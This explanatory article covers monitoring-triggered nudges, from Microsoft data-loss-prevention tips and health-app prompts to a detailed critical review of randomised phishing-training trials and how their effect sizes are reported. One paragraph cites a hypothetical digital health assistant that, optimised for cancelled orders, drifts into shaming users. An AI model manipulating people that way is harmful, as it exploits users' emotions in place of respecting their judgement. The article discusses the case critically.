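# When AI systems steer human decisions through monitoring-triggered nudges

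## What a monitoring-triggered nudge is

A monitoring-triggered nudge is a prompt that a computer system sends because it has observed or predicted a particular behaviour, and that the person is free to ignore. The trigger is the event or predicted risk that sets off the prompt. Employers use these nudges to correct staff who mishandle data or fall for scam emails, hospitals use them to point out a step a clinician may have missed, and health apps use them to encourage people to walk. Some of these systems use AI, but many do not, and much of the field evidence on whether automatic correction works comes from systems without it.

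Suppose an employee attaches a spreadsheet of customers' bank details to an email and addresses it to someone outside the company. Before she presses Send, a bar appears above the list of recipients with a warning that the message seems to contain sensitive information. She can remove the attachment, delete the account numbers, or send the email as it is. Microsoft's *Send email notifications and show policy tips for DLP policies*, a guide to the company's data loss prevention (DLP) tools, describes such a bar, which Outlook displays while the user is still writing.

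### The five steps

Systems that send monitoring-triggered nudges repeatedly observe what a person does, infer something from it, decide whether to interrupt, send a message if so, and record what follows. Any of these steps can fail, and the person usually can't tell which one did.

Observation fails mostly by missing cases. Microsoft's tips appear in desktop Word or Excel only if the file is stored on a company site that the policy covers, so a copy on the employee's own disk triggers no tip in those programs. Observation can also collect more than the task needs, as when software has to scan every draft to find the few that contain account numbers.

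Inference is harder, because the software detects only a string of digits in a certain format, which is weak evidence that someone is making a mistake. The digits may be an invoice number, or real account numbers being sent to an auditor who is entitled to them. Microsoft accepts that staff sometimes need to share personal data with colleagues, and lets users report false positives so that administrators can adjust the rules. Users don't report missed cases this way, because they don't notice when a prompt fails to appear.

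A monitoring system needs a threshold for when to interrupt. In Microsoft's illustrative policy, a user who shares a document inside the organisation sees only a tip if it contains fewer than five instances of personal data. If it contains more than five, the system blocks sharing. The user can override the block by giving a business reason, but only if the recipient is inside the organisation. A lower threshold catches more mistakes but also interrupts more people who haven't made one. Alert fatigue sets in when people receive too many prompts, or too many wrong ones, and start to ignore them. Microsoft tries to limit the number of prompts by showing only the tip from the most restrictive rule that matches. Health apps can interrupt far more often. *Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions for Behavior Change in Physiological Health Outcomes*, a systematic review, found eleven cases in which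 the system could send a prompt at any minute.

At the sending step, both the timing and the wording of the tip can cause problems. According to Microsoft, Outlook does not by default hold a message for checking when the user presses Send, and the tip can appear some time after the text is typed, so a fast sender may never see it. The standard text, "Your email conflicts with a policy in your organization", doesn't identify the problem or how to fix it. People are far less likely to ignore a warning that comes with concrete steps, according to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (Sunstein (2014), in *Nudging*). *Override a block when Microsoft 365 flags sensitive information*, staff guidance from the American college Bowdoin, does include such steps, advising staff to cut an identity number down to its last four digits or share a restricted link instead of an attachment. Most health prompts also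 lack explanations, and the systematic review found only one study in which the prompt explicitly gave the reason it appeared.

The last element is a record of the person's response. When someone at Bowdoin overrides a block, the software logs the action and the reason the person typed, and the college's security staff review the logs. Such logs can be incomplete. On Microsoft's user forum, manojviduranga (2026) reported in *Purview DLP Behaviours in Outlook Desktop* that users could send a flagged email without choosing any of the reasons on offer. Even a complete log doesn't show whether sending the file was a mistake, so designers who tune a system to reduce overrides may teach staff to comply when they should use their judgement.

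Health researchers have more exact terms for much the same loop. They call a system that adapts its support to a person's changing state a just-in-time adaptive intervention. *Missing data in microrandomized trials* illustrates the parts with a study of people quitting smoking. At each decision point, every two hours of the waking day, the system takes a tailoring variable, in this case the participant's own report of stress. An if-then decision rule then selects a prompt with an easy self-control technique, a prompt with a more demanding one, or no prompt. The proximal outcome is whether the participant used such techniques in the past hour, and the distal outcome is seven consecutive days without smoking by week 12. An employer's prompt also has a proximal outcome, such as an attachment removed today, and a distal one, such as fewer leaks over the year. A system can improve the first without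 improving the second.

### Nudges and their neighbours

The term "nudge" in this sense comes from Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler. In *Nudge* (2008), they define it as any aspect of choice architecture that changes behaviour predictably "without forbidding any options or significantly changing their economic incentives". Choice architecture is the way a person's options are arranged and presented. They add that a nudge must be easy and cheap to avoid. For example, putting fruit at eye level in a cafeteria is a nudge, but banning junk food is not.

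The employee with the spreadsheet could also be influenced in other ways. An intranet page that lists which data the company treats as sensitive is information. A message that points out a danger, such as an external address or 200 account numbers in the file, is a warning. An instruction from her manager not to send such files is an order, and it binds her even when the software would let the email go. A penalty makes her lose something, such as a bonus, if she sends the file. A block stops the email. *What is a Nudge?*, a page on a Harvard blog, distinguishes nudges from penalties with an example from household energy. A report that compares your use with your neighbours' is a nudge, but a tax on excessive use is not.

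Orders, penalties and blocks are clearly not nudges, but whether information and warnings count is contested. Sunstein includes disclosure, warnings and reminders, along with GPS devices and alarm clocks. Tor (2026), in *A Better Nudge Definition for Behavioral Public Policy*, complains that most writers on nudges, including Thaler and Sunstein, have ignored the original definition. Tor would reserve the term for interventions that work primarily through behavioural processes, which excludes traditional disclosure. On that view, the bar above the email would presumably qualify because its position and timing catch a distracted person's attention, not because of the facts it contains.

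A prompt that lets the employee continue only after she types a reason is harder to classify. Microsoft's software treats it as a block with an override. Typing six words takes little effort, but it is more of a burden when a security office will read them, and if a manager raises the matter at her next appraisal, the prompt has become the first step in a penalty. We therefore can't tell from the on-screen text alone whether a prompt is a nudge. That depends largely on what happens afterwards to people who ignore it, which they may not know.

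### What monitoring and AI add

A monitoring-triggered nudge targets one person because of what that person did or seems likely to do. The textbook nudge is a default, such as enrolling all new staff in a pension plan and letting them opt out. It is the same for everyone, is in place before anyone acts, and need not leave any record beyond the choice itself. A monitoring-triggered nudge arrives at a moment its designer chose, which is much of its appeal because, as Sunstein notes, reminders work best when people can act on them immediately. It also leaves a record, which an employer or software vendor may later use for purposes unrelated to the behaviour that triggered it.

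Monitoring also weakens the familiar defence that nudges are unavoidable. Thaler and Sunstein point out that a cafeteria has to lay out its food in some order, so no design is neutral. Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, doubts that this makes nudges inevitable in any substantial sense, and compares the claim to saying that urban planning is inevitable because people live in cities, when many old cities grew with little planning. The defence barely applies to triggered prompts, because an email program must have some layout but doesn't have to monitor what people write.

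A simple rule, such as one that counts account numbers in a draft, can trigger a nudge without AI. AI widens the range of possible triggers and responses. A language model can process free text, so a draft that mentions an unannounced merger can trigger a prompt even if it contains no account numbers. A model fitted to past behaviour can estimate who is likely to make a mistake next, so the prompt can come before any mistake. *Digital Twins for Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions (JITAIs)* describes health systems that use wearable sensors to infer when someone is at risk or receptive to help, and reports that the design of their decision rules increasingly relies on AI.

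AI can also write the message to fit its reader. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, imagines a digital health assistant that draws on a user's recent purchases and outputs "You should be ashamed of yourself for ordering that meal". If the assistant also learns from users' responses, it could start shaming them without anyone having intended it. The software will drift towards shaming if its designers optimise for cancelled orders and shaming leads more users to cancel than a polite note does.

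Yeung (2016) gave the first full statement of the worry about such systems, before today's chatbots existed, in *'Hypernudge'*, an article that reached print in 2017. Yeung compares a speed hump with the navigation function in Google Maps. A driver can disregard either one, but the hump slows every vehicle, including ambulances, while Google Maps responds to a missed turn by working out a new route from live data on the car and the traffic. Yeung calls the second kind of nudging a "hypernudge", in which a networked system keeps rearranging each person's options as data come in. The data flow in three directions. A person's behaviour changes what that person sees next. The same data go back to the choice architect, who can store them and use them for other purposes. Trends across the whole population also feed into the adjustments for each individual.

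Yeung is concerned partly about scale, since a speed hump affects a car or two at a time and a change to Facebook's algorithm can affect millions of users at once. Yeung is also concerned about secrecy, because the mechanism of influence sits inside software that outsiders cannot inspect. Yeung does not think privacy notices solve the problem, because few people read them (Yeung cites an estimate that doing so would take 244 hours a year) and no one can give informed consent to uses of data that the company has not thought of yet. An office prompt is only partly hidden, since the employee can see the bar above her email but not the threshold that triggers it or who will read the log. Yeung calls the technique extraordinarily strong, but supports this with examples and theory and does not measure how much hypernudges influence people.

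Manipulation is one of two moral terms that critics of these systems tend to use. It means influence that is wrong because of how it works on a person's decision-making. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) distinguishes it from coercion and rational persuasion, and reports no agreement on what makes an influence manipulative. Rival accounts define it in terms of trickery, pressure or bypassing reason. Klenk's shaming message is a test case for these accounts.

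Paternalism is interfering with or steering a person's choice for their own good, without their consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* defines it similarly, but requires an interference with liberty or autonomy. Thaler and Sunstein apply the word to any policy that tries to influence choices so as to leave the choosers better off by their own judgment. The motive matters on both definitions. A prompt that guards customers' bank details is meant to benefit the customers and the company, so it is not paternalistic towards the employee. A prompt about her diet might be, unless she had asked for it.

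### Telling whether a prompt works

Whether a prompt is objectionable is a separate question from whether it has any effect. Sunstein, an advocate of nudges, calls randomised trials indispensable because some nudges that look promising fail in practice.

Suppose that in February 10% of a company's 2,000 employees send a sensitive file outside without good reason. On 1 March the company randomly assigns half the staff to get the prompt. For the other half, the control group, the prompt is switched off but the software keeps counting. In March the rate is 6% among those with the prompt and 8% in the control group, where it fell perhaps because a leak at a rival firm was in the news. Only the two-point gap between the groups can be attributed to the prompt, half the four-point drop that a before-and-after comparison would suggest. A control group, as the trials researcher David Torgerson told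 the University of York (2012), lets you compare a new measure with what would have happened without it. Random assignment matters because a department that volunteered for the prompt might already have been more careful. Even with random assignment, the gap could be due to chance. With 1,000 people in each group, a gap at least this large would turn up about one time in twelve if the prompt had no effect.

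Before-and-after comparisons are especially likely to mislead for triggered prompts, because these prompts go to people who have just slipped. They were often having an unusually bad week, and would on average do better the next week even without a prompt.

A fall from 8% to 6% can be reported as an absolute fall of 2 percentage points or a relative fall of 25%, since 2 is a quarter of 8. If the rate had gone from 0.8% to 0.6%, the relative fall would still be 25%, but the absolute fall would be only 0.2 percentage points, or 2 people in every thousand instead of 20. A vendor has every reason to quote the relative fall, but an employer needs the absolute one to decide whether the interruptions are worth it.

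Real trials show the same gap between the two measures. In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) compared nudge trials published in academic journals with 126 randomised trials covering 23 million people, including every trial run by two of the largest "Nudge Units" in the United States, teams that apply nudges in government. The journal trials raised take-up of whatever the nudge promoted by an average of 8.7 percentage points, a relative increase of 33.4%. The government trials raised it by 1.4 percentage points, or 8.0%. The journals' average effect was therefore about six times as large in percentage points but only four times as large in relative terms, because the starting rates differed. The figures imply starting rates of roughly 26% in the journal trials and 17 or 18% in the government ones. Selective publication, made worse by small samples, explained about 70% of the difference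 in effect sizes. These were nudges in general, not AI prompts, but they suggest that an effect of one or two percentage points is ordinary for a nudge that works.

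## The UC San Diego Health trial: training shown after a wrong click

Phishing emails pose as messages from a trusted sender to get people to click a harmful link or give away a password. Many employers send their own staff harmless imitations, which is called simulated phishing. An employee who clicks the link is usually taken straight to a page that explains the mistake and how to avoid repeating it. This page, called embedded training, is a monitoring-triggered nudge because the click triggers it and the employee is free to close it. It doesn't need AI, so results from phishing tests apply to AI prompts only by analogy. But employers can test thousands of people at a time and record who clicked.

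UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system, turned its own phishing tests into a randomised trial between January and October 2023. Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), analysed the results for 19,789 full-time employees, including doctors, nurses and office staff. Each employee received about one fake phishing email a month for eight months. The emails used ten lures, or stories meant to get the reader to click, such as a speeding fine or a new dress code. An employee failed a test by clicking the link, and nobody checked whether that person would then have entered a password.

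### Who saw what

The hospital randomly divided its staff into five groups of about 3,950 and kept them in those groups throughout. People in the control group who clicked saw a 404 error, the page a broken link produces, with no mention of phishing. Each of the other four groups saw a different lesson instead. The generic static lesson was a page of tips, such as hovering over a link before clicking it. The generic interactive lesson took the reader through a sample phishing email with questions about its warning signs. The contextual versions of these two lessons used the email that had just fooled the reader as the example.

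The hospital also varied the order of the lures, so in a given month some people in every group got a shared document while others got a warning about their account. It assured staff that their results would not affect their employment, which supports treating the training page as a nudge rather than the first step in a penalty.

Everyone, including the control group, kept receiving the fake emails, and the odd error page may have made some people suspicious. The trial therefore measures what a lesson adds to being tested, so an employer can't use it to judge what a testing programme achieves compared with having none.

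### Seventeen clicks in a thousand

Averaged over the ten lures, the failure rate was 13.76% in the control group and 12.04% in the training groups, a difference of 1.7 percentage points. Ho and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that adjusts for the lure, the month and each person's earlier failures. It gave an odds ratio of 0.905 (95% confidence interval 0.863 to 0.950). The odds of clicking are the chance of clicking divided by the chance of not clicking, so a failure rate of 13.76% means odds of about 0.160. Multiplying by 0.905 gives odds of 0.144, or a failure rate of 12.6%. By this calculation, the benefit is a little over one percentage point, which is small but unlikely to be due to chance.

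UC San Diego's own summary, *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don’t Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams*, reports that training reduced the likelihood of clicking by 2%. This is a rounded difference in percentage points. In relative terms, the training groups clicked about an eighth less often.

The choice of lure affected failure rates far more than the training did, as the rates for each email show. The last column is the simple average of the four training groups.

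| Lure | Control group | Training groups |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook password reset | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| Stolen login | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| Open enrolment for benefits | 9.0% | 6.8% |
| Shared document | 9.6% | 6.8% |
| Shared medical document | 9.9% | 9.1% |
| DocuSign request | 11.1% | 10.0% |
| Building evacuation plan | 11.7% | 8.6% |
| Speeding ticket | 20.4% | 18.3% |
| Dress code | 30.0% | 27.1% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 30.8% |

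Training prevents about 17 clicks for every 1,000 of these emails the hospital sends. Clicks varied much more with the email's subject. Across all staff, trained or not, emails about an Outlook password drew about 18 clicks per 1,000 sent, while those about vacation policy drew 308.

This makes the difficulty of the lure a serious confounder, a factor other than the training that can change over the same period and alter the failure rate. If a security manager sent the vacation email in January and the password email in June, clicks would fall by 94% even if nobody had learned anything. Keeping every lure on one theme wouldn't solve the problem, since the enrolment email and the vacation email both concern staff benefits and one fooled four times as many people as the other. In *Pwning Phishing Training Through Scientific Lure Crafting*, a conference talk on the trial, Dameff and Mirian (2025)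 said, "Whoever controls the lures, controls the failure rate!" They also urged employers to stop punishing staff who fail.

Ho and colleagues conclude that organisations would probably get more for their money from technical protection, such as hardware login keys and password managers that fill in passwords only on the correct site. That is plausible because these tools can still work after someone has clicked, but the trial didn't compare them with training.

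### Why the lessons changed so little

Over half of all visits to the training page ended within ten seconds. Depending on the version, between 37% and 51% of visits registered as zero seconds, though software that blocks the timing script may account for some of those. People reached the end and pressed the button that marks the lesson as complete in only 24% of visits. Ho and colleagues cite a laboratory study in which volunteers spent 15 minutes on training, and this difference may be one reason laboratory results look so much better.

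Alert fatigue doesn't seem to explain this. People completed 23% of the lessons they saw for the first time and 24% of later ones. But the page appeared at most once a month, so this is a weak test of fatigue.

The trigger also reached too few people. In a typical month about 10% of staff clicked, so about 90% learned nothing from that month's exercise. Yet avoiding one email was a poor predictor of avoiding the next. The share of staff who had failed at least one test rose from 9.7% after the first month to 56% after the eighth, and hundreds of people avoided seven emails and clicked on the last. Mirian told the local broadcaster KPBS that "each month, a new set of users is failing" (*Study concludes cybersecurity training doesn’t work*, 2025).

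The trial's totals give a rough idea of how much clicking depends on the person. Staff clicked on nearly 13% of all the emails sent. If every employee had been equally likely to click, about 64% would have done so at least once. The actual figure was 56%, so some people are more prone to clicking than others, but the result isn't far from what chance alone would produce. A single click is therefore weak evidence that an employee needs the training more than a colleague does.

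The 1.7-point figure is an average over a group in which a large minority never clicked and so saw no lesson. The effect on those who did see one may be larger. Comparing them with colleagues who never clicked wouldn't reveal it, because clickers and non-clickers differed to begin with. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) instead sets out to put statistical bounds on such effects.

### Compulsory lessons and completed ones

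UC San Diego Health already has compulsory training, which an employer might consider if people close the page. It is a yearly online course, bought from the training company KnowBe4, that deals heavily with phishing. Ho and colleagues found that how recently people had taken the course made practically no difference to their odds of failing a test. For every 30 days since the course, the odds were multiplied by 0.998, with a confidence interval from 0.996 to 1.000. Even this tiny change would mean that people click slightly less as time passes after the course, the opposite of what would be expected if the course helped.

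This part of the study was observational and had no comparison group of people who had never taken the course, so it could detect a benefit only if the benefit faded. Earlier studies found that gains on security quizzes disappear within one to five months, so fading is a reasonable assumption, but a benefit that lasted for years would produce the same flat line.

In the trial's most hopeful result, people who chose to finish an interactive lesson had about 19% lower odds of failing a later test than people who were shown one but didn't finish it (odds ratio 0.809, confidence interval 0.730 to 0.896). People who finished a static lesson did no better than those who didn't, and people who finished several did worse. Each completed static lesson was associated with 18.5% higher odds of failing (odds ratio 1.185, confidence interval 1.110 to 1.266).

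Nobody assigned people to finish the lessons, so these figures may reflect the kind of people who finished rather than what they learned. Conscientious employees may be more likely both to finish lessons and to check links. With the static lessons, the bias would make training look worse, because only people who keep clicking get the chance to complete several. Ho and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities but lean towards thinking the content had a real effect. They argue that if conscientiousness fully explained the results, people who finished a static lesson should also have done better, but they didn't. Likewise, if repeated completion only identified habitual clickers, it should also have predicted more failures among people given interactive lessons, but it didn't (odds ratio 0.934, with a confidence interval that includes 1).

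The first argument is weakened because finishing meant different things in the two formats. A reader could complete a static lesson by scrolling down and pressing a button, but had to answer every question to complete an interactive one. People completed 33% of the generic static lessons and 16% of the generic interactive ones. Those who finished the interactive lessons were probably more diligent, so the static lessons are a poor check on how much diligence matters.

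The randomised groups give a cleaner comparison, because chance decided who was offered which format. Averaged over the ten lures, the failure rate was 12.1% in the two static groups and 12.0% in the two interactive ones. Few people finished, so a real benefit for those who did could be lost in that average. But an employer who merely swaps one format for the other should expect next to nothing. The same comparison counts against the idea that static pages do harm, at least at this hospital, since both static groups did better than the control group. (An earlier experiment at a Swiss company did find that staff who were shown a static page failed more often than untrained colleagues.)

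### A second trial, at a financial firm

UC San Diego Health is a single employer, and its policies prevent the researchers from sharing their raw data, so evidence from elsewhere is valuable. Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, tested 12,511 employees of an American financial technology firm. They call their study a reproduction, but the firm gave the training before the test, not in response to a wrong click. Employees received either conventional instruction alone or instruction with an interactive exercise, while a control group of 462 received no training beforehand. The firm then sent each person one fake email.

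In the control group, 9.8% clicked, compared with 10.5% of those with training, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.450). The interactive exercise made no clear difference either. Training also didn't significantly change how many people reported the email to the security team (8.9% without training and 9.7% with it), an outcome the San Diego trial didn't study.

Because the control group was small, the true effect on clicks could plausibly be anything from a benefit of about 2 percentage points to a harm of about 3.5. The San Diego benefit of 1.7 points lies inside that range, so the two trials don't conflict. Despite the title, Rozema and Davis have shown only that training at this firm had no large effect.

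The trial's evidence on lures is firmer. The researchers rated each email with the Phish Scale, a method from the US standards institute NIST that combines the number of visible clues that an email is fake with how well its story fits the recipient's work. People clicked on 7.0% of the easy emails, 8.7% of the medium ones and 15.0% of the hard ones. This shows that difficulty can be partly measured from the email itself, without knowing how many people clicked. In their analysis, difficulty accounted for only 0.7% of the variation in who clicked, but training accounted for less than 0.05%.

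It's less clear which features make a phishing email hard to recognize. Jacobs, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) tested 26 clues of five types on more than 50,000 Walmart employees, of whom 7.22% clicked. Preliminary results from a follow-up survey suggest that the type of clue made no difference to whether people clicked.

One result at the financial firm, however, suggests that training may help against hard emails. Rozema and Davis report no significant interaction between training and difficulty, but their p-value for clicks is 0.014, below the usual threshold of 0.05. Training seemed to raise clicks on easier emails and lower them on hard ones, and its effect was nine to ten percentage points more favourable on the hard ones. That would be useful, since a competent attacker will send hard emails. But if the firm split its control group evenly, only about 150 untrained people received a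 hard email. The San Diego lessons also hardly helped against the vacation email, the hardest in that trial.

In an earlier poster from the same project, *Does Phishing Training Work?* (2025), Rozema and Davis found that, among about 4,000 staff, those who did the interactive exercise reported phishing 37% more often than the baseline group. In the full sample, the reporting rates were 9.9% and 8.9%, a relative difference of about 11% that was no longer statistically significant.

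### The 52% reduction

Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues (2025), in *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, reach a much more positive conclusion. They followed more than 1,300 employees at 20 subsidiaries of a European holding company through 2024, sending each up to ten fake emails. In this study, employees failed if they clicked a link, downloaded a file or submitted information. Anyone who failed had to complete a short course before resuming normal work, so the training was mandatory rather than a nudge. The failure rate was 8.5% in January, before these courses began, and averaged 4.2% in the last three months of the year. They report a 52% reduction within six to eight months and credit the training.

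The company randomly assigned staff to 30 groups, but only to vary which emails they received. Everyone who failed got the course, so there was no untrained comparison group.

Several other things changed during the year. The researchers used 31 email templates, whose failure rates ranged from zero to 36%, and no one received the same template twice. The total fall over the year was 4.3 percentage points, less than half the gap between an email about updating HR records (10.8%) and one about a Google Drive file (1.8%). The lowest monthly rate, 2.8%, came in August, when many staff were on holiday. New employees also affected the figures, because during hiring periods they made up less than 10% of the workforce but accounted for about a quarter of the failures.

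A second claim has the same flaw. Tóth and colleagues report that about 70% of people who failed once did not fail again. Their conclusion restates this as people being 70% less likely to repeat the mistake, a different claim that needs a comparison group. By their own breakdown, 35.5% of all staff failed at least once and 23% failed exactly once, so about 35% of those who failed did so again. After a compulsory course, then, people were about as likely to fail again as the average employee was to fail at all. This doesn't prove that the course was useless, since people who have clicked once are probably more prone to clicking than average.

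Companies that sell training rely on the same kind of comparison. KnowBe4 (2026) reports that the share of employees likely to fall for a phishing email is 33.2% before training, 20.1% after 90 days and 4.2% after a year, based on 14.8 million users. The company calls this a 79% reduction, though a fall from 33.2% to 4.2% is 87%. The announcement doesn't mention an untrained group or whether the emails stayed equally hard to spot. Organisations that keep up a programme for a year may also differ from those that have just started one.

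Roger Grimes, who works for KnowBe4 and admits to a bias, dismisses studies like the San Diego one as limited and badly run. In *Does cybersecurity awareness training deliver any value?*, he says such studies never follow KnowBe4's recommendations, which include testing staff at least once a month. But UC San Diego Health tested its staff about that often. *Beyond the Click* (Dawkins and Haney, 2026) still calls the value of phishing simulations "a hotly-debated topic". KnowBe4 is unusually well placed to help settle the debate because it has millions of users. It could show an error page instead of a lesson to a randomly chosen few per cent of those who click, and publish what they do next.

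## Lesson or reminder: experiments at a Swiss company and a Florida health company

When an employee fails a phishing test and a training page appears, she learns that an email fooled her, is reminded that real scams exist, gets tips on spotting the next one, and discovers that her employer can see what she clicked. In the San Diego trial, such pages cut failures by 1.7 percentage points, but most visits lasted only seconds, so the tips may not have caused the improvement. If a reminder alone works as well, an employer could send one to everyone without waiting for mistakes. If the page works because employees fear their employer, it is hardly a nudge. Neither the San Diego trial nor the other experiments on this question used AI.

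### A page that seemed to make things worse

The most discouraging result comes from *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021), a study at a company with more than 56,000 employees in logistics, finance, transport and IT. Between July 2019 and October 2020, 14,733 of them each received eight fake emails. Employees failed if they fully carried out the unsafe action an email prompted, usually entering a password on a fake site or enabling macros (small programs) in an attached file. A random half of the participants saw a training page if they failed, and the other half did not. The page explained the test, pointed out the clues in the email and offered a video and quizzes, but employees could close it immediately.

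The half with the training page failed more often than the other half (2,730 times against 2,155). Each half received about 58,900 emails, so the failure rates were 4.6% and 3.7%. More people in the trained half also clicked on at least two of the emails (801 against 647).

Lain and colleagues suspect that the page gave people a false sense of security. After the experiment they sent a questionnaire to 1,000 participants, and 151 completed it. Of those who remembered the page, 43% chose the statement that seeing it made them feel safe, and 40% chose "the company is protecting me from bad emails". People have a reason to be less careful next time if they mistake the page for a security system that has just stopped a real attack. But the respondents were few and had volunteered, and people may also feel safer because they now know what to look for. The survey can't show that this feeling caused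 the extra failures.

The size of the harm is doubtful too. The page could affect people only after their first failure, so about the same number in each half should have failed at least once. In all, 3,747 people failed a total of 4,885 times, so 1,138 were repeat failures. If repeats alone explained the gap of 575 failures between the halves, the trained half would have had about 856 of them and the untrained half about 282, a ratio of three to one. Yet the trained half had only 24% more people who clicked on two or more emails. Some of the gap therefore probably came from first failures, before people had seen the page. The experiment is stronger evidence that the page didn't help than that it did harm.

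A different prompt in the same experiment worked far better. For two thirds of the participants, Outlook displayed a warning above each fake email that it looked suspicious. People without a warning clicked on 10.1% of the emails, people with a short warning on 3.6%, and people whose warning also listed the reasons for suspicion on 3.3%. The difference between the two warnings was not statistically significant, so drawing attention to the email seems to have mattered much more than explaining what was wrong with it. However, the warnings had an unfair advantage because the company put them only on its own fake emails. Every warning was therefore correct, and staff saw no false alarms that could have taught them to ignore later warnings.

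### Separating the parts

Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024), in *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, tried to find out which part of a correction works. They followed 4,554 employees of a Swiss company from August to October 2021. Each employee received three fake emails over six weeks. Employees failed a test if they entered login details on a fake site, but not if they only clicked the link.

The company randomly assigned people to nine groups by combining two sets of three options. After a failure, people saw the training page immediately, got a link to it by email the next morning, or received no training. The company also sent some people a warning email after each failure, promised others a box of chocolates for reporting a phishing email, and did neither for the rest. The control group received nothing and wasn't told about its failures.

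The table covers people who failed at least one test and shows how many of them failed again. It leaves out the groups with the chocolates.

| Response to a failed test | People who failed at least once | Failed two tests | Failed all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (control group) | 127 | 23.6% | 7.9% |
| Training page at once | 151 | 21.2% | 0.7% |
| Warning email alone | 136 | 14.0% | 1.5% |
| Training page and warning email | 143 | 13.3% | 0.7% |
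| Training the next day | 146 | 13.7% | 0.0% |

All four responses did significantly better than no response. But the warning email, which contained no training, did at least as well as the training page, and people who got both did no better than people who got the email alone. The email also did somewhat better at preventing clicks. Among people who had failed once, 6.6% of those who got only the warning clicked on all three emails, compared with 12.6% of those who got only the page and 15.0% of the control group.

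Lain and colleagues conclude from this that embedded training works by reminding people to be careful, and that its content contributes little. Their interviews with 25 employees, 20 of whom had failed at least two tests, support this conclusion. Almost everyone who had seen the training page admitted they hadn't read it. Some had no time, others felt they knew enough once they realised it was a test, and one closed the page when they saw its picture of a fish. The few who did read it already knew the rules, even though they had fallen for all three emails. One described getting through a mass of emails by clicking "Next, next, next". Many said they needed a reminder from time to time.

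Only ten people in the control group, one in the group with the training page and two in the group with the warning email failed all three tests, so the large differences in those rates come from very few people. Counting everyone who failed at least twice is safer, and gives 31.5% of the control group, 21.9% of those with the page and 15.4% of those with the warning. On this count, a gap as large as the one between the page and control groups would turn up about 7% of the time by chance alone.

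The training group also happened to have a larger share of people who failed a first test, 30% against 25% in the control group. As a result, the training group entered login details in response to 12.3% of all the emails it received, compared with 11.6% for the control group. A security manager who looked only at the overall failure rate would have seen no benefit from the page.

### A reminder with the manager in copy

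The warning email combined a reminder with the threat of extra work. After an employee's first failure, the company warned that a second would mean compulsory online training. After a second failure, the employee had a week to complete the training. The company copied these emails to the employee's manager, who had to check that the training took place.

So the experiment doesn't show the effect of a reminder by itself. Lain and colleagues admit that they never tested nudges in isolation, and they ask for research on whether nudges can be separated from threats. The results fit a mixture of the two. Repeat failures were highest with no response, lower with a page that carried no explicit threat, and lowest with an email that did, though the difference between the page and the email may be due to chance. People may also have become more careful because, unlike the control group, they were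 told that they had failed. A general phishing reminder sent to everyone wouldn't include that information.

Next-day training did as well as immediate training, which seems to undercut the popular idea that people learn best at the moment of the mistake. Busy employees may well prefer to read about phishing later. But this comparison has a similar complication, because the two versions differed in pressure as well as timing. Supervisors enforced a seven-day deadline for the delayed training, while anyone could close the immediate page.

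Lain and colleagues also report that compulsory training didn't help people who had failed twice, but the numbers are too small to conclude much. Of the 21 people in the warning group who failed at least two tests, two (10%) failed all three, compared with ten of 40 (25%) in the control group. If anything, this suggests a benefit. Some of the 21 must also have had their second failure on the last test, so there was no later email to show whether the training had worked.

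The chocolates made no detectable difference to how many phishing emails people reported or how often they fell for one. Only a few interviewees knew about the offer. Some disliked the idea, including one who said, "I don't think you have to reward people for doing the right thing".

### Confusion and overconfidence

The interviews also lend some support to the false-security explanation. One person thought the training page was a feature the IT department had built to protect staff from attacks. Another, who had fallen for two of the three test emails, was confident they had never received real phishing at work. A third was completely sure that two of the emails were bad but opened them anyway. People can become careless in two ways, by trusting the IT department to stop real attacks or by assuming that any suspicious email is just another test. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* reports a pattern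 among university staff that would also fit people taking more risks when failure has no consequences.

Yet people who saw the page in the six-week experiment repeated their mistake less often. If the page misled some of them, another effect outweighed this. Lain and colleagues suggest that their results differ from the earlier ones because the tests were spaced differently. In the 2021 study, employees received eight emails over fifteen months, roughly one every two months, so a reminder could have worn off before the next test. In the later experiment, the tests came about two weeks apart. The difference in spacing would explain why the page showed no benefit over fifteen months, but not why trained staff did worse. Explaining that requires either false security or a difference between the two halves that existed before the training.

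### Reminders without a threat

*Informing, simulating experience, or both* (Baillon, de Bruin and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment at the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs that comes closer to isolating the reminder. The ministry sent a fake phishing email to half of the 10,929 staff in the study. At the end of that day it sent all of them, whether or not they had fallen for it, a short note saying the email was fake. The note contained no tips and no threat. Half of this group, and half of everyone else, later received three infographics on what phishing is, how to recognise it and what to do about it. Forty days after the first fake email, the ministry sent another one to everyone in the study.

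In the control group, 22% of staff gave away a password. The rate was 16% among those who had only the infographics, 14% among those who had only the fake email and the note, and 13% among those who had all three. Since the control group had received no earlier test, the eight-point drop with the fake email and note includes the effect of being tested at all, which the San Diego trial couldn't measure.

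The tips added almost nothing for people who had already been through a test, which supports the reminder reading. The infographics also worked on their own, but three emails about phishing in three weeks are reminders as well as lessons, so this doesn't show which part of them helped. Baillon and colleagues also don't rule out fear as an explanation. The note contained no threat, but its readers may have realised that the ministry could find out who gave away passwords.

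Content seems to matter more in a study of 409 employees at a German state surveying office, who attended a compulsory session of three to four hours that partly covered phishing. In *An investigation of phishing awareness and education over time*, Reinheimer, Aldag and colleagues (2020) found that employees were better at telling phishing from genuine emails straight after the session and four months later, but not after six months. The researchers then tried four refreshers. A video and a set of interactive examples kept performance up for at least another six months, while the text versions did less well. One of those texts covered exactly the same material as the interactive examples, so it should have worked equally well if people had needed only a reminder.

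However, Reinheimer and colleagues asked people to judge screenshots of emails. Anyone deciding whether a screenshot shows a scam is already paying attention, which the Swiss interviewees found hard to do during a working day. Lessons may help people recognise phishing without doing much to make them look for it.

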